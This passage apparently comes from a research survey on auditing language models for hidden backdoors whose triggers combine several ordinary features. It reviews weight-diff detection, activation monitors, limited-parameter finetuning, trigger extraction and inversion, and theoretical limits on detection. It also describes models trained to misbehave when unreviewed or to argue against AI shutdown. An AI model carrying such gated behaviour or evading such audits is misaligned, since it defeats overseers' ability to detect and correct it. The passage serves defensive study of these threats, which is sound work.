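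Khilar didn't test topic triggers, and the method may not suit them. The training signal for a feature like being in Portuguese would be spread over thousands of words rather than tied to one token, and those words mostly occur with normal replies.

The method also doesn't locate the gate. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method reads, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another case, the trigger still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. The score therefore detects a trace that training left, and the computation that controls the behavior may be elsewhere. All the counted results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

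### Topic triggers and control models

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested topic triggers. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. Three respond to a fixed string. The fourth makes the model bring up whales whenever a prompt is about classical music, and the fifth makes it take a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentions him. Training included other kinds of music and 20 other public figures as near misses. None of the backdoors required several conditions.

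Their best method looks for the behavior by finding the main directions in which ΔW changes what each layer adds to the residual stream. It then estimates how each direction would affect the model's output and lists the words that direction makes more likely. The researchers compared this with two methods that run both models on ordinary text, one measuring differences in activations and the other differences in next-word probabilities. They also trained a second version of each backdoor to leave less trace on prompts without the trigger.

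This table gives the rank, out of 72,558, of the best word that describes the behavior. The activation and weight methods use the same technique to translate directions into words.

| Compared | Whales | Whales, less trace | Musk | Musk, less trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Activations | 40 | 2,694 | 2,126 | 4,491 |
| Outputs | 1 | 274 | 116 | 31,740 |

The music model mentioned whales on only 2% of prompts without its trigger, yet comparing its output probabilities with the reference model's ranked a whale word first. Training the model to leave less trace removed that clue, but the weight method still worked. The weight method ranked a suitable word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, which include one backdoor trained in two ways.

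The auditor's job would be harder than it looks from these ranks, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor gets a list of words and has to notice that "whale" is odd. If the hidden behavior were leaving out a security check, there might not be any odd word on the list.

The closest case in the study is a backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests. In one version, the weight method ranked a refusal word first. But it also ranked a refusal word second in a control model, which had trained on the same prompts and always refused. The ranking was therefore evidence that training had involved refusals, but not that a trigger could turn them off.

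Petrowitsch and colleagues also search for the trigger by ranking words by how well they match the changes in the weights that read from the residual stream. A trigger word ranked first for the Musk model and second for the music model. In the controls, which had learned normal replies to the same prompts, the best trigger words ranked second and third. The method therefore picked out the topics of the training data, whether or not those topics controlled the model's behavior.

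The federal-job model lacks controls like these. They test weights rather than activations, so they don't show that its high near-miss scores came from the training prompts alone, but they make that explanation more plausible. An auditor would still have to test any suspected condition.

### Using weight changes to monitor prompts

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) come closer to testing a conjunction. They take the 20 main directions of ΔW from each of two matrices in every layer. They then record the normal range of alignment between the model's activations and each direction, and flag any prompt that falls outside it.

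Their tests included the composite trigger of Huang and colleagues. The monitor flagged every prompt with this trigger, for both an adapter and 15 fully retrained models, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. These results cover full triggers, so they don't show how the monitor responds to near misses.

The method did worse on an adapter with several triggers that included the ordinary words "2024" and "OpenAI." It flagged 27% of triggered prompts before the model replied and 67% by the end of the reply. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because those words were common in the data that set the normal range, and detection improved a lot when they used other words. Portuguese, cloud configuration and deadlines are also common, which could cause the same problem for the coding assistant.

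The monitor still needs a prompt that contains the trigger, but it takes little enough compute to run on a lot of text. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three released models on a million conversations and had another model summarize the most extreme ones for each direction. A million of the coding assistant's usual prompts would contain its trigger about 125 times, but those prompts would be summarized only if they were among the most extreme.

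A simpler approach classifies the weights without any prompts. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarize each adapter's changes with 20 numbers and train a classifier on them. The classifier correctly labeled all the test adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The label doesn't identify the behavior or its conditions, so at best it gives the auditor a reason to keep looking. This kind of detection may also get harder as models get larger. Khilar cites a detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 (chance is 0.5) on models with 7 billion.

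### Without the original model

Outside auditors often don't have the model the suspect was made from. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a substitute from another family. They used Llama-3.1-8B to imitate two of their Qwen models, the ones that respond to racist prompts and to emotional distress, and added a layer to translate between Llama and Qwen activations.

Ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for random orders. For the top ten groups, it was at most 0.13. Full triggers still scored about +3 to +4, but near misses scored between −0.2 and +0.8, so they would have given an auditor almost no leads. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the model with two conditions.

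The weight methods depend even more on the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan analyzed the suspect model's weights without subtracting the original's, detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. Khilar's method needs the original to represent the tokens, as well as clean models for comparison. In an early test with only the original as a reference, part of the trigger still ranked first in one model, third in another and fifth in a third. But in another test, the method found all three triggers with the comparison to clean models and none without it. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume throughout that the auditor has the original.

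Even with the right original model for comparison, the hidden behavior may account for only a small part of the difference in weights. Backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models. If the coding assistant's long training run included only a few faulty examples, the main directions of ΔW would mostly reflect the rest of the training.

The original model may also contain the gate if its training data already included the examples that taught the coding assistant to omit its check. Subtracting one model from the other would then remove the gate from the difference.

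## Can the behavior be elicited without its conditions?

An auditor who suspects that the coding assistant omits security checks may be able to test for this without finding the prompt that triggers it. The auditor can briefly train the model on ordinary English requests answered with code that lacks those checks, and measure how quickly it starts omitting them. A model that already omits checks in some situations should need less training than one that never does.

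Kane and colleagues developed this idea into a test called limited-parameter finetuning. Earlier researchers had found that a little finetuning unlocks abilities hidden behind a password. Kane and colleagues instead looked at behaviors that any model could produce but most don't, and they restricted how much of the model the training could change.

### How the test works

The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behavior and attaches an adapter to the model. The auditor then trains a random fraction p of the adapter's weights on these examples, usually for 100 steps, and keeps all other weights fixed. Every few steps, the model answers a set of new prompts, and another language model scores how strongly the answers show the behavior.

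Some behaviors are harder to learn than others, so the auditor repeats the training with all of the adapter's weights and computes the recovered-elicitability ratio:

R(p) = e(p) / e(100%).

Here e(p) is the score after training a fraction p of the weights, and e(100%) is the score after training all of them for the same number of steps. A ratio of 0.8 means the limited training reached 80% of the score from full training.

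The behavior's appearance doesn't by itself show that the model already had it, because the auditor trained the model to produce it. The auditor has to compare the result with a control, either a similar model believed to be clean or the same model trained on a different behavior.

### Five models and their controls

The main test used the five models that misbehave only when their standing instructions indicate that nobody reviews the replies. One of them normally warns a user who plans to run a marathon next month after 12 years without exercise. With the no-review instruction, it just recommends a hotel near the starting line. The other four agree with faulty reasoning, recommend tempting short-term choices, argue against shutting down AI systems, or stop partway through a list of tasks. Each model has a control that always behaves well.

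The ten prompting techniques that failed to tell these models from their controls were a weak comparison. They used leading questions, such as why the model skips safety warnings, and half of them began the model's answer with an unfinished confession. A model without the behavior can complete that confession too, and the judge counted any recognizable description of the behavior. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well other kinds of prompting would work.

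For limited-parameter finetuning, Kane and colleagues used 450 examples of each behavior, none with the no-review instruction. When 5% of the weights could change, every test model showed its behavior more strongly than its control. The gap was widest at 3–10% for most behaviors, and at 10–50% for the model that leaves tasks unfinished.

The controls had been trained on only about half as many examples as the test models, so the pairs differed in more than the hidden behavior. A second experiment avoided this problem by comparing the test models with one another. The researchers trained all five on each of the five sets of examples, again changing 5% of the weights. Four models each recovered nearly all of their own hidden behavior but not the other behaviors. The exception was again the model that leaves tasks unfinished, a behavior that none of the five learned well.

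### Other models

Kane and colleagues also tested seven of the 13 AuditBench models they considered. They kept only models that showed their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. The results therefore don't cover the other six models, whose behavior was weaker or less distinctive.

This time, the training examples were related to the hidden behavior but weren't instances of it. In one example for the model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, the assistant endorses a bookshop manager's plan for a new window display even though the display drew 9% fewer visitors in a test. The manager has no connection to Anthropic, so the example doesn't meet the behavior's condition.

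All seven models learned the related behavior more readily than Qwen3-14B did, most clearly when 10–20% of the adapter's weights could change. An auditor's guess about the behavior therefore doesn't have to be exact. However, Qwen3-14B had none of these models' extra training, and some of the difference could come from extra training of any kind. Comparing the seven with one another would have helped rule this out.

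The researchers then studied behaviors that nobody is known to have planted. Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google, tends to express apparent distress after several turns of a conversation. When trained on distressed answers to puzzles, Gemma reached its full level of distress with 15–25% of the adapter's weights allowed to change. Two similarly sized models from the Qwen and OLMo families did not reach their full levels of distress at any fraction up to 25%.

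Gemma also learned distress more easily than it learned to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence. With 5% of the weights, the ratio was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both of the others. But Gemma already scored 15 out of 100 for distress before any training, compared with 35 after limited training and 39 after full training. The ratio doesn't subtract the starting score, so it would have been 15/39 = 0.38 with no training. Subtracting the starting score gives (35 − 15)/(39 − 15) = 0.83, which is still far above the ratios for the other two behaviors.

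The ratio also depends on when training stops. Gemma's score under full training peaked at 61 after 20 steps and then fell to 39. The limited training recovered only (35 − 15)/(61 − 15) = 0.43 of the increase to that peak.

By comparison, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B started near zero, scoring at most 1 out of 100 before finetuning on falsely claiming to have run code, lashing out at users, and recommending hard drugs. The WeirdChat search had found prompts that make this model produce the false claims, but none that produce outbursts in roughly a million attempts or drug recommendations in roughly 920,000. With 5% of the weights, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two. Outbursts first appeared at 10% of the weights, with a ratio of 0.24, and drug recommendations at 15%, with a ratio of 0.11.

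This agrees with the search, but the false claim may also just be easier to learn. Claiming to have run some code departs only slightly from an ordinary helpful answer, while developers usually train models not to abuse users or encourage drug use. Even a model that never makes the false claim might therefore learn it before the other two behaviors. Testing a second model with the same three sets of examples would help settle this, but Kane and colleagues compared behaviors only within Qwen.

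### Why the fraction of weights matters

If too few weights can change, no model learns the behavior and all the scores stay near zero. If all of them can change, 100 training steps are enough to teach the behavior to a clean model too. Between these extremes, models that already have the hidden behavior score higher than clean ones. A plausible reason is that a small change can redirect mechanisms the model already has but can't build them from scratch.

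The useful range varied between experiments:

| Comparison | Fraction of weights that separated them |
|---|---|
| Most of the five test models and their controls | 3–10% |
| The model that leaves tasks unfinished and its control | 10–50% |
| AuditBench models and Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
| Gemma and two other models, for distress | 15–25% |

An auditor doesn't know the right fraction in advance and has to try several. Kane and colleagues' 993 runs on the five test models and their controls took 291 hours of processor time, or about 18 minutes each. At that rate, testing seven fractions on a suspect and a control would take about four hours for each suspected behavior. Larger models take longer, and runs in the comparison of Gemma with the two other models took about an hour each.

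### Would it work on a conjunction?

Nobody has tested whether a behavior that requires several conditions at once can be elicited without them. The hidden behavior in each of the five test models depends on a single condition, and none of the other models is known to have a behavior that requires several.

The number of conditions may matter little. Suppose the auditor trains the coding assistant on English requests for login pages, answered with code that lacks a security check. If the gate is hard, these requests give it no gradient, so the training can't open it directly. But the training can still connect ordinary requests to the parts of the model behind the gate, which turn its signal into code without a check. This would take about the same amount of change to the model whether the gate has three conditions or ten.

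The auditor's work would then grow with the number of suspected behaviors instead of the number of feature combinations. One set of examples could test for missing security checks, regardless of which features trigger them.

The coding assistant may also be a hard case because any model that can write code can leave out a security check, so a clean model might learn to do so almost as fast. Two of the five test models leave something out too. The one that omits warnings separated clearly from its control at 5% of the weights, but the one that leaves tasks unfinished had the least clear result of the five. Each of these models also learned its behavior from about 7,200 examples. A habit that the coding assistant picked up from a few faulty examples might leave much less for the test to detect.

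Even with a clear positive result, the auditor could conclude only that the assistant probably omits checks somewhere, not that the conditions are Portuguese, cloud configuration and deadlines. The auditor might get a hint of these conditions if the gate is soft, because requests that meet only some of them would already produce part of the signal. A partly retrained assistant might then start omitting checks on Portuguese cloud requests before others, but this is also untested.

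Knowing the behavior would still reduce the work of a random search. The auditor could run 24,000 ordinary prompts and have a program look for missing checks, instead of having people read the code for anything unusual.

An auditor who never thought of missing security checks would not have run the right test. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behavior or flags a clean model, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

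### Recovering the training examples

Language models memorize some of their training text. If the coding assistant could repeat the faulty examples it learned from, the auditor could read the conditions in them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that models with a backdoor often reproduce the examples that planted it, including the trigger.

Their scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message itself, often followed by a reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, looks for strings that recur in the results, and cuts them into short candidate triggers. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, which in simplified form is

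L = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D.

A measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and D measures how likely it still is to give its normal reply. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight these terms. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and D, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies.

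The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that give a fixed hostile reply after a fixed tag, and it raised no false alarms on clean models. It also detected five of six models that write vulnerable code after a fixed phrase. It recovered most or all of the phrase in four of them, and in the fifth it found a different string that also made the code less secure.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method requires no knowledge of the behavior. This is true of the extraction, but the final check on the code-writing models used a program that looks for security flaws. An auditor would need a different check for a behavior that affects neither security nor the similarity of the replies.

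Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behavior, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token tag worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers. They also note that their tests focused on fixed triggers and that other backdoors can respond to context.

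An auditor could probably extract much less from the coding assistant. Each faulty example would express the three conditions in different words, so the scanner would have no distinctive string to look for. The next step would also fail, because the auditor can't turn an English request into a Portuguese one by putting a few words in front of it. A person might still notice an unusual number of Portuguese cloud requests among the extracted texts, but only if the model reproduced those examples often.

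Haselhorst and colleagues tried extraction on their Harry Potter model, which had learned to misbehave when a prompt combined a certain topic with an obsessive tone. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to this trigger, and it would not have set off the behavior. About 5% of the training examples contained the full trigger, so about 26 of the texts would have contained it if the model had generated prompts in the same proportions.

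By comparison, the trigger appeared on average in 42–51% of the texts from the models that write vulnerable code, and in 54–95% of those from most of the models with a fixed reply. But half of those models' training examples contained the trigger, always in the same words. The Harry Potter trigger was about a tenth as common in training, which may explain some of the difference.

Activation-matched finetuning ranked the Harry Potter model's one related text near the top, but it would have had no related text to rank if the model hadn't produced one.

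### Asking the model for its trigger

A model that responds to a trigger usually can't name it when asked. One explanation is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns that A leads to B often can't work out that B comes from A. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored models to overcome this.

They first trained each model on reversed copies of its own training examples, so that it learned to produce a prompt from a reply. This alone barely helped. They then used reinforcement learning. The model received a prompt without the trigger and had to guess what the trigger was. The researchers added its guess to ten prompts and measured how often the bad behavior appeared. The reward was

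reward = S × (1 + T) / 2,

where S is the share of prompts on which the guess worked and T is a bonus for short guesses, between 0 and 1. A guess that never works gets no reward, however short it is.

Success was measured as the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. Across five backdoors, the average overlap was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between about 0.54 and 1.00 after it. The lowest score afterward came from a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model named only five of them, but that was enough to set off the behavior.

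Early in training, almost every guess received almost no reward, a problem any search faces with a hard gate. To address this, Shen and colleagues saved the few guesses that worked and reused them in later steps. In a run without this reuse, the model produced the correct trigger 13 times, but training still settled on worse guesses.

All five triggers were fixed strings, and only one had several parts: four nonsense words that had to appear in an exact order. The training data included 2,000 examples that paired part of this trigger with a normal refusal, so the model had learned to ignore partial triggers. A filter based on the method's guesses could still tell prompts with the full trigger from prompts without it with 99% accuracy.

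Changing one word at a time would have been a poor way to find that trigger, because the model was trained not to show the behavior when only part of the trigger was present. The reversed examples probably helped by teaching the model to write whole prompts containing the trigger, so it could recall all four words together. In a test on another backdoor, reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples.

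Reversing the examples requires the original training data, including the bad examples. A developer has that data, but an outside auditor usually doesn't. The auditor also has to know what the bad behavior is in order to reward guesses that produce it.

With the coding assistant, the reward would favor an instruction to leave out security checks over an accurate description of the three conditions, because the instruction is short and would probably work on most requests. Something similar happened with the backdoor that makes a model write vulnerable code. During training, the model proposed many natural phrases that led to vulnerable code even though they were not the trigger.

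An auditor could instead ask the assistant to describe the kind of request on which it omits checks, then have another model write ordinary requests that fit the description. To remove the shortcut, the auditor would reward each description by how often the check is missing and reject any that ask for insecure code. With a hard gate, the description "Portuguese requests about cloud configuration" would earn a reward only when one of the requests happened to mention a deadline.

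## What can no audit guarantee?

Better engineering might fix the weaknesses of the methods described so far. Other limits hold for every method of a certain kind, and researchers have proved several of them. These theorems usually concern the worst case, showing that every such method fails on some model, often a very artificial one. Whether a theorem also covers behaviors that require a combination of a few ordinary features depends on how its proof constructs that model.

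### When the test prompts miss the trigger

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers an auditor who draws m prompts from a test distribution, sees only the replies, and has to estimate how much harm the model will do in use. The trigger occurs in a share e of the test prompts and a share u of the prompts from real users. On a scale from 0 to 1, a triggered reply does L more harm than a normal one. For any method of estimation, there is a model on which the average error is at least

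(u·L / 4) · (1 − e)^m.

The proof uses a safe model and an unsafe one that differs from it only on the trigger, and a coin flip decides which one the auditor gets. With probability (1 − e)^m, no test prompt contains the trigger, so both models give the same replies, although their true harm differs by u·L. An estimate below the midpoint between the two harm values is off by at least u·L/2 if the model is unsafe, and an estimate above it is off by at least that much if the model is safe. Since the replies are identical, the auditor ends up on the wrong side half the time, which gives the factor of 1/4.

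The argument does not depend on the form of the trigger, so the bound applies to the coding assistant. With 1,000 test prompts and a trigger in one prompt in 8,000, (1 − e)^m is 0.88. Suppose L is 1 and a consulting firm in Lisbon buys the assistant. If half of the firm's requests contain the trigger, the bound is 11 percentage points. If users instead send the same mix of prompts as the auditor, the bound is only about 0.003 points. The theorem is therefore most worrying when real use differs from the tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that a company tests mostly on dry roads and then sells to someone who lives in a snowy region.

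The bound weakens as the number of prompts the auditor uses approaches 3/e, the number that random sampling needs. It also assumes that the two models behave identically whenever the full trigger is absent. The image generators that Chen and colleagues modified don't meet this assumption, because prompts that nearly match the trigger sometimes set off the hidden behavior.

### Triggers scattered at random

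In the worst case, an auditor who chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier replies can't escape the problem either. For m such prompts, Srivastava proves that the average error is at least

(e·L / 4) · (1 − m·e).

This proof scatters the triggers over all possible prompts in a way that looks random. Finding that one prompt is harmless therefore doesn't help an auditor predict whether another is. Each new prompt has the same probability e of being a trigger, no matter how the auditor chooses it.

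Scattered triggers are about equally rare in tests and in use, so the formula contains e rather than u, and the guaranteed error is tiny. For a trigger as rare as the coding assistant's, an auditor who reported zero harm would typically be wrong by about one part in 8,000. More importantly, choosing prompts adaptively doesn't make a hit more likely.

The coding assistant's triggers are much more orderly because they all share three features. An auditor can raise the chance of a hit well above e by putting several suspicious features in one prompt. After a hit, the auditor can find the conditions by removing features one at a time. This wouldn't work with scattered triggers, because changing one word of a trigger would almost always produce a harmless prompt.

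Part of the argument still works for conjunctions. If a hard gate requires three features chosen at random from 1,000, then 100,000 prompts with 10 features each have at most about a 7% chance of opening it, whatever strategy the auditor uses. Unlike in Srivastava's theorem, a shorter list of features would help a great deal.

### If the auditor already has a good probe

Srivastava also considers an auditor who can read the model's internals with a probe for the hidden condition. Let s be the share of triggered prompts that the probe flags and t the share of other prompts that it correctly leaves alone. Its quality is γ = s + t − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. If the probe flags a share q of users' prompts, the auditor can correct for its mistakes and estimate how often the trigger occurs:

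u = (q − (1 − t)) / γ.

A probe that catches 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts has a quality of 0.89. If it flags 5% of users' prompts, the trigger occurs in about 4.5% of all users' prompts.

Srivastava says that an auditor can estimate the total harm to within a, with a probability of failure of at most η, by collecting 18/(γ²a²) · ln(12/η) prompts from real use and the same number from testing, where γ is the quality of the probe. For a probe of quality 0.9, an error of one percentage point and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 1.2 million prompts from each source.

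However, the proof estimates the harm of triggered replies incorrectly. Suppose 10% of prompts contain the trigger, the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of prompt, and only triggered replies do harm. The estimate for those replies should be 1, but Srivastava's formula gives 0.56. The formula for u is sound, but the sample size for total harm doesn't follow from the proof.

Even a corrected theorem would assume that most of the coding assistant's problem was already solved. Measuring s requires known examples of triggered prompts, and an auditor who has those has already found the trigger. The theorem also requires a sample of real users' prompts, but an auditor with that sample could run the model on it and score the replies directly, which would take about 18,000 prompts for the same precision. A probe would mainly help when the harm is hard to recognize in the replies.

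### Finding the combination in data already collected

Suppose the auditor has millions of logged requests that include the full trigger, with a list of each request's features and a record of whether the reply contained a security check. In the worst case, finding the combination of features that triggers the behavior can still take too much computation.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) proved this for fairness audits of classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions. In its toy example, a classifier accepts all black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so an auditor who checks race and gender separately finds nothing wrong.

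An audit can measure unfairness toward a group by multiplying the group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. With d yes-or-no attributes, there are at least 2^d groups to check. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to d, so the obstacle is computation.

The proof turns the search for an unfair group into a prediction problem, in which a learning algorithm tries to predict the classifier's decision from each person's attributes. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all people but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population. The rule "yes for members of this group, no for everyone else" then predicts 62% of the decisions correctly. Conversely, if a rule predicts noticeably more than half of the decisions correctly, either the people for whom it predicts yes or everyone else form an unfair group.

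An algorithm that always finds unfair groups could also always find a rule that beats chance, if one exists, and vice versa. Finding such a rule is called weak agnostic learning ("agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the data perfectly). Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always do this for conjunctions, so no efficient fairness audit can always succeed for groups defined by conjunctions.

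This hardness depends on allowing conjunctions of any length. A computer can check all 166 million triples of 1,000 features, but not all of the roughly 2.6 × 10^23 combinations of ten.

An AND gate is also easier to spot than the toy example, because each condition is individually correlated with the behavior in data that contain the full trigger. Among Portuguese requests, the coding assistant omits the check once in 400 replies, which is 20 times its overall rate. If it never omits the check for any other reason, the auditor doesn't need to search, because the conditions are among the few features that all the faulty replies share.

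Ordinary mistakes make this harder. In a million requests with a 1% rate of unrelated omissions, the higher rate for Portuguese would still stand out by about five standard errors. If the rate of unrelated omissions were 19%, the difference would be about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance.

Kearns and colleagues emphasize that common learning methods often solve problems that are intractable in the worst case. They tested this on data about crime in 1,994 US communities, with 18 attributes that mostly concerned race. One algorithm learned to predict which communities had high crime, and another used linear regression to look for groups with unusual false positive rates. Together, the two algorithms produced classifiers ranging from 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to 21% error with no measured unfairness. But a better search might have found an unfair group that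 the regression missed.

### Judging one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a monitor that has to decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function from some class of functions.
2. An input drawn at random from the distribution becomes the trigger.
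3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the normal function on at most a share e of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about 1 − c·V·e or 1/2, whichever is higher. Here c is a constant and V is the VC dimension of the class, which measures its flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

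To win, the defender draws many small samples of inputs and labels them with the function's outputs. Most of these samples contain no input on which the two functions differ. The defender learns a new function from each sample and takes a majority vote of their outputs on the suspicious input. If the result differs from the output of the function being checked, the defender reports a backdoor. This defense is efficient whenever an efficient algorithm can learn functions in the class. A rarer trigger makes this defense easier because fewer samples include it.

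The class in the theorem has to contain whole models, because the defender must predict the coding assistant's normal reply, which means learning to write code from samples of its output. Conjunctions alone are easy to learn, and the VC dimension of conjunctions of 1,000 features is only about 1,000. But the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only triggers rarer than about one in billions of prompts.

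The guarantee also depends on the trigger being random, but a person who plants a backdoor chooses its conditions, and accidental conditions come from the training data. Christiano and colleagues show that the defender can lose badly if the attacker chooses the trigger. The game also gives the defender the suspicious input, so even a perfect defense would not help an auditor find such an input before release.

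Decision trees are closer to the coding assistant's gate. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, so every path through it is a conjunction. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count the tests along an input's path and flag the input if the path is unusually long. This requires no learning or samples.

Neural networks have no such visible path, and looking for unusual activity in individual parts may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that hides a rare conjunction. It differs from a simple formula on one of 2^n possible inputs, yet each of its parts receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. The conjunction becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for the class of all logic circuits of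 reasonable size.

### Does any trigger exist?

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks how hard it is to decide whether a ReLU network has a trigger at all. The trigger here is a patch, a set of fixed values written over a fixed part of the input, like a sticker in the corner of a photograph. The question has two parts, one inside the other:

Is there a patch such that, for all inputs that carry it, the network gives a certain answer?

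A single counterexample rules out a proposed patch, but no one knows an efficient way to confirm one in general. Checking one patch is already about as hard as certifying that a network is robust to small input changes. The auditor must also search through the possible patches, and 25 positions with two possible values each give about 34 million of them.

Problems of this "exists, for all" form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many times they alternate between "exists" and "for all". Wurm proves that the patch problem is complete for this level, so it is as hard as any problem there. Even an instant robustness checker therefore wouldn't by itself let an auditor solve the problem efficiently unless the hierarchy collapses, which most computer scientists think is unlikely.

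When a gate requires three features from a list, the "exists" part covers a limited number of triples. The "for all" part also matters less to an auditor. If a gate opens on 95% of the prompts that meet its conditions, the exact answer to Wurm's question is no, but a few prompts with the right combination would reveal the gate.

Wurm's result is also a reason to distrust some reconstructed triggers. Gradient searches often let a patch take values between the permitted ones, and an intermediate value can act as if a feature were neither present nor absent. In Wurm's example, this makes a network appear to have a trigger even though no permitted patch works. An auditor who adds half of a "Portuguese" direction to a model's activations could be misled similarly.

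### What cryptography can and can't hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some classifiers can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker can't achieve this kind of secrecy if they can teach the trigger only through the labels of training examples. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognize the trigger from labeled examples, a defender with as many labeled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same procedure to learn the trigger.

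Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together. With a more complicated secret key, neither rose above chance, so no backdoor in the experiments both worked and resisted reconstruction.

This is encouraging if a model learned its gate from faulty examples. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem. If the coding assistant had learned its behavior from 500 triggered examples, finding another 500 among its ordinary prompts would mean searching about four million on average.

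### Assumptions that would make the task tractable

The worst-case theorems cover triggers with any number of conditions or no recognizable structure. An auditor who can rule out triggers with many conditions and those with no recognizable structure has a much easier problem.

| Assumption | How it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every condition is on a known list | The auditor can test a finite set of combinations | The list omits a condition |
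| The gate has at most three conditions | The number of combinations grows with the cube of the list's length | The gate has four |
| A clean reference model is available | Differences between the models provide leads | The reference contains the same gate |
| The gate is soft | Near misses can guide a search | The gate is hard |

The first two assumptions can give a guarantee if the behavior always appears when its conditions hold, the auditor always notices it, and no other feature blocks it. Under these conditions, if the model behaves normally on prompts that cover every triple of the listed features, then no combination of up to three of those features triggers the behavior.

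A clean reference model doesn't provide this kind of guarantee. Proving that two ReLU networks agree on every input is co-NP-complete. Wurm places this one level below the patch problem, but it remains intractable in the worst case. The reference can still produce useful leads, as Haselhorst and colleagues found.

Srivastava's bounds apply to a soft gate unless its partial signal reaches the replies, but an internal audit may be able to use a signal that never appears there. The bounds also don't cover limited-parameter finetuning, the method of Kane and colleagues, because it changes the model's weights instead of just reading its replies. Finetuning could therefore succeed where sampling would fail, but there is no theorem on how often to expect this.

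Testing can't confirm all of these assumptions. A model with a hard four-condition gate could pass a test of every triple, so the auditor needs some other reason to believe that three is the limit. Records of how the developer built the model might provide one. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the secret key used to build their hardest construction could easily find its trigger. For the coding assistant, the closest equivalent to that key is the batch of faulty training examples, where an auditor could read all three conditions directly.
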